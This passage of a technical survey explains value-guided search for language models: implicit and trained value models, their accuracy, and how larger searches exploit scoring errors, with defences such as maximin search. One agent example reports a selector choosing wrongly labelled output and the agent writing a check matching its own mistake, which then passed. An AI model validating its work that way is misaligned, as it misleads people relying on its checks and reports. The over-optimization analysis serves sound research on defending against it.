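with V* in units of the KL coefficient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, call this ratio an implicit value function. The term V*(x) is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between them. Anyone who has both the tuned and the untuned model can compute the ratio, even if the developers kept the reward model private.

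To steer a third model, p_base, the program samples from

p(z | s) ∝ p_base(z | s) × ( p*(z | s) / p_ref(z | s) )^w

where w sets the strength of the guidance. If the third model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the tuned model 0.3 and the untuned model 0.1, then with w = 1 the token's weight is 0.6 before rescaling. All three models have to share a vocabulary.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also trained explicit value models with the regression loss. In their tests, explicit values ranked chunks of several tokens better, while implicit values were better for adjusting single tokens, most clearly on a sentiment task. Their method therefore uses implicit values to sample tokens and explicit values to run a beam search over chunks. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, guidance from 7-billion-parameter models raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5% to 26.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct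 and from 25.6% to 33.8% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

### Values constrained only on average

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to the regression loss because it gives every position in a response the same target. With enough responses per prompt, the targets would average out to the true value. But their training data came from fixed public datasets, and a long partial text rarely appears more than once in such data. The value models they trained by regression gave nearly uniform values beyond the first tokens of a response.

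They instead require only the average value over a response to match its reward:

L = ( (1/T) Σ_t V(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y) )²

They compared the losses by using the values to reweight every token and scored the results with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, and the zero point is arbitrary.

| Values from | Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, harmlessness | Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness |
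|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Regression | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Aggregate matching | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

Aggregate matching did better in all four tests, each on 100 prompts. It also produced lower values for passages that made a response worse. Hu and colleagues found that the guidance was often just as effective when they applied it only to the 20% to 80% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain.

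However, the method does not suit a search that needs a terminal value, because the loss no longer trains V to estimate expected reward. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the second brings a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The true value is 0.5 after the first token and 1 or 0 after the second. On a successful response these values average 0.75 rather than 1, so they have a positive loss. The loss is zero for a network that outputs 0.5 and then 1.5 or −0.5, and also for one that outputs 0 and then 2 or 0. The reward therefore does not determine the network's output on a complete response, and comparing that output with the value of an unfinished branch would be unsafe.

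### Predicting the probability of success

When a response is simply right or wrong, the value model can predict the probability of success. In *KARL*, the loss at each position is

−[ r ln σ(V) + (1 − r) ln(1 − σ(V)) ]

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is the network's raw output, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss skips documents that the search tool returned, since the policy did not write them. It is lowest when σ(V) equals the share of continuations that end in a correct answer.

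A classifier trained on which responses were correct outputs a probability between 0 and 1, whatever constants the trainers used to normalise the policy's reward. Suppose they normalised a reward of 0 or 1 with μ0 = 0.3 and σ0 = 0.46. A correct answer would earn 1.52 and a wrong one −0.65, so a PPO value of 0.43 would mean a 50% chance of success, but someone without the constants could not work that out. The classifier's output for the same text would be 0.5. If a checker is available for some finished answers, its output of 0 or 1 is already on the classifier's scale.

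This does not help with rewards that measure degrees of quality, such as a reward model's score. A search that subtracts KL penalties would still need σ0, because the penalty coefficient is σ0β in units of the original reward.

Known units also allow a weighted vote over finished answers, where each response adds its value to the total for its answer. Suppose three responses give the answer 12, each with a value of 0.2, and two give the answer 7, with values of 0.6 and 0.7. An ordinary vote picks 12, while a weighted vote picks 7 by 1.3 to 0.6. If an unknown offset added 1 to every value, 12 would win by 3.6 to 3.3. A weighted vote is therefore unreliable with PPO values whose zero point is unknown.

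### Value-Guided Search

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of this kind for long mathematical reasoning. They used about 50,000 problems with checkable answers. For each problem, they collected 14 solutions from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each solution at four random points, and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it from each point. This gave 56 labelled continuations per problem. After they dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, 2.5 million continuations remained, containing more than 30 billion tokens.

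The labels were "correct", "incorrect" and "incomplete" (for responses that hit the length limit). A 1.5-billion-parameter network learned to predict the label at every position in the continuation, and its predicted probability of "correct" is the value. The loss excludes the tokens before the cut because larger models wrote some of them, and the value is meant to describe what the small model would do.

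The search works on blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of eight, it samples two next blocks for each of four partial solutions and keeps the four results with the highest values. It repeats this until the solutions are finished, then takes a weighted vote. With larger budgets, it runs several searches in parallel. The finished solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so the search chose between blocks only two or three times per solution. Scoring took less than 1% of the computation.

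The tests used 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and a similar competition, HMMT. A single response from the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 19.4% of them, and an unweighted vote over 256 responses solved 39.7%. The table shows what each scorer added with the same budget of 256. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the best result as 64, but the results table and the main text give 256.)

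| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on pairs from the same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Weighting finished answers with the value model added 3.5 points, and using it to guide the search added another 2.5. More than half of the benefit therefore came from scoring finished answers, which the PPO value model failed to do on the sentiment task. However, picking the single highest-valued answer did worse than the weighted vote at every budget, and searching first did not help when the final answer was picked this way. A vote requires several responses to agree, so one mistakenly high value is less likely to decide the result.

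In another test, Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random but kept the weighted vote. This did worse than choosing blocks by value, so the values also helped in choosing between unfinished solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from avoiding responses that reached the length limit, which the value model had learned to predict. Up to half of the original model's responses reached it. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy, even though they gave the search more chances to choose.

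The same value model helped less with stronger policies. With the 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of 128, it raised accuracy from the unweighted vote's 50.5% to 56.4%. With the 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64, it raised accuracy only from 59.6% to 61.0%. On AIME 2025, the search with the larger model scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% for the unweighted vote, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's reasoning differed too much from the training data, and recommend training a new value model for more capable policies.

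*KARL* applied the method to its document-search agent, with two candidates per step and a 4-billion-parameter value model. The test questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which each answer is one person or thing that meets several conditions scattered over many web pages. The agent reached 70.4% accuracy using several guided runs followed by a weighted vote. In separate tests without this search, it scored about 57%.

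The weighted vote again did better than an unweighted vote or picking the highest-valued run. It also did better than the developers' other method, in which the agent reads several of its own answers and writes a final one. Unlike voting, that method also works on open-ended questions, because it doesn't require short answers that a program can match. The search also retrieved more of the relevant documents, although the value model was not trained on that measure. With 230 test questions, the 70.4% result has a standard error of about 3 points.

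### How accurate are PPO's value networks?

*VinePPO* tested the accuracy of PPO's value networks. It sampled 256 continuations from the policy at each intermediate step of a solution and treated the fraction that reached the right answer as the true value of that step. This estimate has a standard error of at most 0.03. The main test used DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

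Early in training, few of the value network's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, and this share rose only to about 65%. The network systematically gave high values to some hopeless solutions and low values to some promising ones. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where prediction should be easier. *VinePPO* suggests that the network memorised typical openings and generalised poorly to the more varied later steps.

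A search mainly needs the network to rank alternatives. In another test, the policy wrote five possible next steps from the same point, and the network had to identify the best one. For most of training, the network did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

A standard check had not revealed the problem. The networks' explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in returns they predict, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggested that they were well trained. But because most single steps barely change the chance of success, a network can score well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, without learning which step is better. Anyone planning to search with a PPO value model should therefore test it on alternative continuations of the same text.

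The paper's own method drops the value network and estimates each value from nine extra continuations. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. Nine samples could be this accurate only because many solutions were almost certain to succeed or fail. At a true value of 0.5, an average of nine results has a standard error of 0.17. Training with these estimates gave 46.0% accuracy on MATH, compared with 42.8% for PPO. GRPO, which has no value network, reached 36.4%, so even PPO's inaccurate values were better for training than none.

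Like rollouts, extra continuations need a computable reward, but they can supply accurate training targets and test data while the answers are still available.

### Critics that reason before they score

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary value models are inaccurate partly because they must produce a number in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps however long the text is. The argument relies on constructed problems whose values no such network could compute if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. Writing out intermediate reasoning adds sequential steps.

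The theory concerns worst cases, so the paper's experiments are better evidence of how accurate value models usually are. The researchers trained ordinary value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often Qwen3-8B-Base would solve a problem from a given point, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger models were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. The paper also tested "generative critics", value models that write out their reasoning before making a prediction. These had lower errors at every size, and the larger ones were more accurate.

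A generative critic reads the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and its recent average success rate. It writes an analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. Training first imitates analyses written by GPT-5, then uses reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − (r − v)²

where v is the prediction and r is 1 or 0 for the policy's actual result. This rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance is 70%, predicting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while predicting 1 earns 0.70.

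The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, with and without the information about the policy.

| Critic | With policy information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, by prompting alone | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same model after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 was much better at math than the policy, but its typical error was about 0.36, compared with 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter critic after reinforcement learning. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result to its lack of information about the policy. A value model has to predict how often this particular policy would spoil a good start or recover from a bad one. Information about the policy's size and success rate reduced the error, but training on the policy's actual results reduced it far more. A strong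 general model therefore can't simply replace a trained value model for scoring unfinished branches. This limitation doesn't apply to finished answers, whose correctness no longer depends on what the policy would do next.

Generative critics also ranked alternatives better. Each critic had to pick the next step with the highest true value from several options for the same text.

| Number of candidates | Guessing | Ordinary value model | Generative critic |
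|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic's error was 20% lower than the ordinary model's on the training distribution and 49% lower on unfamiliar general science questions.

In reinforcement learning, the generative critic raised the policy's average accuracy to 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary value model and 50.2% for GRPO. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration. In a tree search, the critic would have to generate a written analysis for every new node, whereas an ordinary value model needs a single pass. Its scores come in steps of 0.1, so many sibling branches would tie.

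### Critics that predict a distribution

*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the single pass but changes the value model's loss. The model divides the range of possible returns into 101 bins and gives each one a probability. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, spread over neighbouring bins. The value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. The rest of PPO stays the same.

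On five sets of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, average accuracy rose from 15.9% with ordinary PPO to 18.7%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% to 48.1%. A simpler classifier with only two outcomes, success and failure, raised that share to 45.7%, but its average accuracy was 15.5%. Predicting a probability gives the value model's output a fixed scale, but in this test that alone did not make the model a better guide for training.

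The paper also compared both value models' predictions with the success rate of 256 continuations from each of 7,680 partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The new model's squared error was 19% lower than the ordinary model's. Most of the improvement was on solutions that would probably fail, which the ordinary model tended to overrate. When the predictions were grouped by size, the largest gap between a group's predictions and its actual success rate was 0.42 for the ordinary model and 0.30 for the new one.

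A better-calibrated value model is not always better at separating good branches from bad ones. *Start Classifying* reports average advantages, and in these runs a token's advantage is the result, 1 or 0, minus the predicted value, so the average predictions can be calculated. The ordinary model's predictions averaged about 0.77 on correct solutions and 0.60 on wrong ones. The new model's averaged about 0.54 and 0.46, so they were less biased upwards but closer together. These averages mix problems and positions, so they do not measure how well either model ranks alternatives at the same point. A search would depend on that ranking, so the calibration figures do not show which model would guide a search better.

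## When does more search against a learned value make outputs worse?

A larger search can produce worse text. In Leblond and colleagues' translation experiments, MCTS with 300 network calls per token scored lower BLEU than greedy decoding. The AlphaZero-style search that Ugadiarov and colleagues tested on GSM8K also lost accuracy with its largest budget. This is partly because choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favours candidates whose scores are too high. The value model also predicts how the text would turn out if the policy continued it, but the search continues it differently.

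### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a value model's score is the true value plus a random error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the highest-scoring candidate's error is positive on average, because a positive error helps a candidate score highest. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), a study of beam search with language models, traces this finding to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on Q-learning, a training method that repeatedly takes the maximum of estimated Q-values.

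For example, a search might choose among two good branches with a true value of 1 and many bad branches with a true value of 0. Each branch's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The search keeps the branch with the highest score. The higher of the two good branches' scores averages 1.28.

| Bad branches | Average of the highest bad score | Chance of keeping a bad branch |
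|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 13% |
| 30 | 1.02 | 29% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 78% |

The value model is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of bad branches changes.

The example's result depends heavily on keeping the number of good branches at two. If instead 2% of all candidates are good, then 1,000 candidates include 20 good ones, and the chance of keeping a bad branch is only 15%. With independent normal errors, drawing more samples from the same policy eventually improves the choice, even though the winner's score is still inflated. More search does harm when the extra candidates are mostly bad, which can happen when a tree search has already tried the likely next tokens and moves on to unlikely ones.

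Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a phrase that makes the value model score a worthless text at about 3. A search over 10 candidates includes such a text about 10% of the time, a search over 100 about 63% of the time, and a search over 1,000 almost always. When such a text is among the candidates, the search nearly always selects it, however many good candidates there are.

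### A lower bound on the chance of failure

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse searches in which a process reward model (PRM) decides which unfinished solutions to extend. They call an unfinished solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. The score of an unfinished solution x after t steps is

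score(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e(x),  with |b(x)| ≤ B_t and e(x) ~ N(0, σ_t²)

where V is the true value, b is a bias of limited size, and e is random noise, independent for each candidate. Both B_t and σ_t stay the same or shrink as the solution gets longer, on the grounds that early steps are furthest from the answer and so hardest to judge.

Suppose the search keeps only the top-scoring candidate. If there are n_v viable candidates and n_b non-viable ones, then for any number λ,

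P(keeps a non-viable one) ≥ Φ(λ/σ_t)^n_v × [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ_t)^n_b ]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Γ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets an error above λ. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to overtake all the viable ones. A weak language model makes failure more likely by raising both factors, since it writes fewer viable steps and more non-viable ones.

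In the example with two good branches and 100 bad ones, Γ is twice σ_t. With the best choice of λ, the theorem shows that the failure rate is at least 25%, which is about half the exact rate of 48%.

The risk also builds up over a solution. If each step has at least a 2% chance of losing every viable candidate, the chance of losing them all at some point in 30 steps is at least 45%. This comes from repetition, since the scores are assumed not to get noisier with depth. *VinePPO* found that the errors of PPO's value networks grew towards the end of a solution, which would make the risk build up faster.

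The definition of viability is weak because, read literally, it makes almost every unfinished solution viable, since the model could notice a mistake at a later step and start again. The theorem also assumes that losing the last viable candidate is irreversible. Both simplifications are reasonable for a model that rarely corrects itself, but they suit recent reasoning models less well.

A wider beam helps because the search fails only if non-viable candidates fill the beam. For a beam of width w, the second factor becomes the probability that at least w non-viable candidates have errors above Γ + λ. In the example with 100 bad branches, keeping four candidates instead of one lowers the chance of losing both good branches from 48% to 19%. The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If the value model overrates one line of reasoning, four versions of it can fill the beam. Even with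 a wider beam, the search must choose one answer at the end.

### Maximin search

To deal with shared errors, Joo and Klabjan assume that the value model makes similar mistakes on similar texts. Their method, maximin search, chooses the group of m candidates with the highest

J = (sum of their scores) − B √( Σ_i Σ_j K_ij )

where the sums run over the candidates in the group. K_ij is the similarity between candidates i and j, from 0 to 1, computed from the PRM's internal representations. B limits how large and how variable the errors can be. The penalty equals the worst total error that the group could have under this assumption, so J is the lowest true total consistent with the scores.

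Suppose the search must keep two of three candidates. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.9. The third scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0 to both. With B = 0.5, the first two together get 1.78 − 0.5 × √3.8 = 0.81, and the first and third get 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89. Ordinary search keeps the first two, while maximin search keeps the first and third.

Setting B properly requires some candidates with known true scores. Without them, Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the step scores vary within each solution. This estimate scales with the scores, and adding a constant to every score changes J equally for all groups of size m. The formula therefore implies that maximin search with this estimate should work even when the value model's units are unknown.

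The experiments tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, on four sets of mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. The paper reports that maximin search improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and did best in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, problem set and budget.

Both figures overstate the results. Four of the 14 wins are ties. The percentages are relative, and the largest come from AIME, where the baseline solved few problems, so a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. Averaged over the four problem sets, the relative gains in the results table are 3% to 28%, depending on the model and budget, rather than 17–35%. In absolute terms, maximin search gained about two percentage points on average. Its largest gain on a bigger test was on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B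 and a budget of 16, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.8%. The gains are modest, but the method adds only about 0.3% to the running time.

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a noise standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell by a relative 12.7% for ordinary search and 1.4% for maximin search. These drops appear to correspond to nine fewer problems solved by ordinary search and one fewer by maximin search. The noise was independent for each score, so the test doesn't measure how well maximin search handles the shared errors it was designed for.

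### Search compared with repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) give direct evidence in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that a larger search can stop helping. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on mathematics problems. For each, they trained a value model that predicts whether an unfinished solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model (PRM) that judges whether each step is correct. Their beam search generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept. They compared it with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of finished solutions independently.

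The table shows the coverage of search minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
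| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In every row, value-guided search did better than repeated sampling with one solution and worse with 32. The gap at 32 was much larger on hard problems. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook search at about four solutions. Search fell behind even though it used several times as much computation, since it generated eight candidates for each step it kept.

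When Yu and colleagues increased the number of solutions, search mostly kept improving, but more slowly than repeated sampling. When they instead kept eight solutions at each step and increased only the number of candidates to choose from, coverage stopped improving and in some cases fell, which is a clearer case of harm.

They traced the problem to the scorers by checking which partial solutions could still succeed. They had the language model finish each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. In 77–89% of the value-guided search's failures, the search had discarded every valid partial solution available at some step. This happened most often when few candidates were valid, as in the example with two good branches. In the remaining failures, the language model had not written a valid step.

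Choosing partly at random reduced these losses. Yu and colleagues sampled eight of 64 candidates to keep, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). Compared with taking the top eight, sampling at a temperature τ of 10 kept at least one valid solution 6.1 points more often on MATH and 11.2 points more often on the level 5 problems left out of training. The value model was trained on targets of 0 and 1, so its scores should mostly lie in that range. A temperature of 10 then makes the choice almost uniform, which means that nearly random selection kept valid solutions more often than selecting the highest scores.

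Coverage favours repeated sampling because it counts a correct solution even if nobody can tell which one it is. This suits formal proofs and code with tests. When the reward is unavailable, someone still has to pick an answer, and value-guided search can do better than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues, for example, improved final accuracy with a value-weighted vote.

### The value model describes a different policy

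Even a value model with no errors predicts something slightly different from what the search needs. It predicts how the text will turn out if the policy finishes it alone, but the search will also choose the later steps.

With exact values, this mismatch can't make the search worse than the policy. Suppose the search takes the step with the highest Q-value and then lets the policy finish. The expected reward is at least the policy's own average, since a maximum is never below an average. Making the same change at the next step cannot lower the expected reward either, nor at any later one. The result is the policy-improvement guarantee:

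V_search(s) ≥ V_policy(s) for every state s

The search can still miss the best text. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 40% after step B, because it usually makes a mistake right after B. A search that would avoid this mistake should choose B, but the values favour A. The search is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, work out what happens when the choice is imperfect. Their agent proposes N actions at every turn, and a selector chooses one to carry out. If J is the expected return from the start of a task, then

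J_search − J_policy = E[ g(s) − e(s) ] / (1 − γ)

Here g(s) is how much a perfect selector would gain over the policy's average by choosing among the N actions, and e(s) is how much the actual selector loses by not always choosing the best one. Suppose four actions have true Q-values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. A perfect selector gains 0.25 over their average of 0.45. A selector whose choices average 0.55 has an error of 0.15 and gains only 0.10. If its choices averaged below 0.45, selection would give worse results than picking an action at random from the four.

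The formula averages over the states that the search visits, but a value model is usually trained on text sampled from the policy without search, which can be very different. Choosing the best of n finished responses makes a given response at most n times as probable as under the policy. Choosing among four candidates at each of 30 steps can multiply its probability by as much as 4^30, or about 10^18. A stepwise search can therefore reach text that would almost never have appeared in the value model's training data.

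A guarantee that allows for a limited error appears in the work of Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*. If every candidate's estimated Q-value is within ε of the true one and the search chooses at no more than K points in the text, then

V_search ≥ V_policy − 2Kε

The factor of 2 arises because the chosen candidate can be overrated by ε while a better one is underrated by ε. With ε = 0.05 and K = 10, the possible loss is 1. If the value is a probability of success, it can't fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real value models often have errors larger than 0.05. But the bound describes the worst case, in which errors mislead the search at every choice, so a search can still succeed when the bound is this large.

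### What happened in practice

Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level selection on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The selectors were general language models stronger than the agents they guided, not trained value models. The table shows averages over two selectors and four attempts per task.

| Agent | 1 action | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
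| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

The weaker agent kept improving with more candidates, but the stronger one did slightly worse with eight than with four. This 1.2-point drop is within the range of chance, and part of it came from timeouts, which rose from 0.4% to 1.5% of attempts. Selecting among candidates cut the number of turns by 40–50%, but the total tokens generated still rose to 3.6–8.7 times the baseline.

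In one task, the agent had to merge three files and label the conflicts `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Without selection, Qwen3.6 succeeded in all four attempts. With selection, six of the eight candidates used the right labels, so a random choice would have had them three times in four. The selector chose one that used `a`, `b` and `c`, mainly because that candidate would run its script immediately. The agent then wrote a check based on its wrong labels, the check passed, and the selector approved the submission.

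The study by Liu, Wu and colleagues is closer to the case of a learned value. Their method, APIVIS, uses search to produce some of the responses for training a policy, with much the same Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving as ReSCALE. For each problem, the policy generated three responses directly and three with search. Wang and colleagues had trained the value model to predict the success of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It stayed frozen while it guided Qwen3 policies that changed during training, so its predictions were always about a different model from the one it was guiding.

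Search still helped on average. Over training, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy was right 23.5% of the time with search and 17.2% without, and the 4-billion-parameter policy was right 35.1% of the time with search and 29.7% without. But searched responses did worse than direct ones on 9.6% of problems for the smaller policy and 13.8% for the larger.

Near the end of training, the value model ranked candidate steps poorly. Its ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.24 for the smaller policy and 0.15 for the larger, and the 0.15 was not clearly different from zero. With the larger policy, the value model's top choice was no better than an average candidate. Liu, Wu and colleagues warn that a frozen value model can become outdated as the policy improves. Their test is consistent with this warning but does not establish it, because they report no ranking from the start of training for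 comparison.

They also trained with limits of 5, 10 and 20 searched steps per response, after which the larger policy's average accuracy without search was 39.2%, 40.0% and 39.8%. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 didn't help, but one training run per setting is too little evidence to conclude that it did harm. With a limit of 10, the search also averaged only 3.9 searched steps per response, so it rarely reached the higher limits.

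### Two checks that a search can lose

A search without the KL penalty or the true terminal reward has less protection against these errors. If the training reward was too high for some phrase, the policy probably learned to use that phrase more often than the reference policy does, so the KL penalty offsets part of the inflated value. With β = 0.15, the penalty subtracts 1.04 for a phrase that is 1,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

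The KL penalty is only a partial check, however, because it compares the policy with the reference policy and does not compare the search with either. A strange token with a probability of 0.001 under both models incurs no penalty. In PPO-MCTS, the limit of k candidates and the policy's role in the exploration bonus discourage such tokens. A larger k or a higher expansion temperature weakens this protection even if the KL penalty stays in place.

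A true terminal reward corrects the value model's estimate when the search reaches the end of a text. Suppose the value model gives an unfinished branch 0.9, but both of its likely endings have a true reward of 0.2. Ignoring KL penalties, once PPO-MCTS has visited both endings and scored them with the true reward, the branch's mean value falls to 0.2 and the search moves to other branches. If PPO-MCTS instead scores the endings with the value model, which gives each 0.85, the branch's value stays high. The value model is likely to repeat its mistake because the same network is scoring almost the same text.

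Liu and colleagues used terminal values for sentiment but kept the KL penalty. Success and perplexity both rose as they increased the search from 10 to 50 simulations per token. They did not test larger searches, so their results do not show where success would stop rising.

### Which defences help?

Keeping the KL penalty takes little extra work if the reference policy and β are available. A PPO value model also learned to predict returns that include the penalty, so there is little reason to leave it out. However, the penalty protects only against errors that the policy picked up in training.

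Keeping dissimilar branches protects against errors that similar texts share, and maximin search does this with almost no extra computation. Adding some randomness to the selection is even simpler, but Yu and colleagues measured its effect only on individual selection steps, not on the final results. Neither method corrects the value model, so an overrated branch can still be selected once the branches are finished.

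Retraining the value model deals with the errors more directly. Joo and Klabjan list several methods that update the scorer or the policy on text produced by search, and note that these need more computation and sometimes the correct answers. Retraining is therefore a job for developers who still have the reward. Based on the policy-improvement formula, they could take unfinished texts from the search, have the policy finish them without search, and train on the resulting rewards. The value model would then be more accurate in the states the search visits and would still estimate the policy's expected reward without search, as the guarantee requires. They would have to repeat the process, because a search with new values will visit new states.

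Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest tracking how well the value model ranks candidates and retraining it when the ranking stops improving.

An independent score for finished outputs can catch errors that the search has already exploited. In the earlier example with 100 bad branches, the search keeps a bad one 48% of the time. If a second scorer has errors of the same size but independent of the first scorer's, and the user accepts only outputs it scores above 0.5, the check rejects about half of the outputs, and only 15% of the accepted ones are bad. Rescoring with the original value model would reject almost nothing, because the search chose the output for its high score on that model. A second model trained on the same comparisons as the first would be less useful than an independent scorer but more useful than rescoring, since the two models probably share some errors.

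A developer can set the size of the search by trying several sizes on a few hundred prompts, having people or a trusted checker judge the outputs, and choosing the size where quality peaks. The developer can't find that peak from the value model's own scores, because the highest score tends to keep rising as the search considers more candidates.
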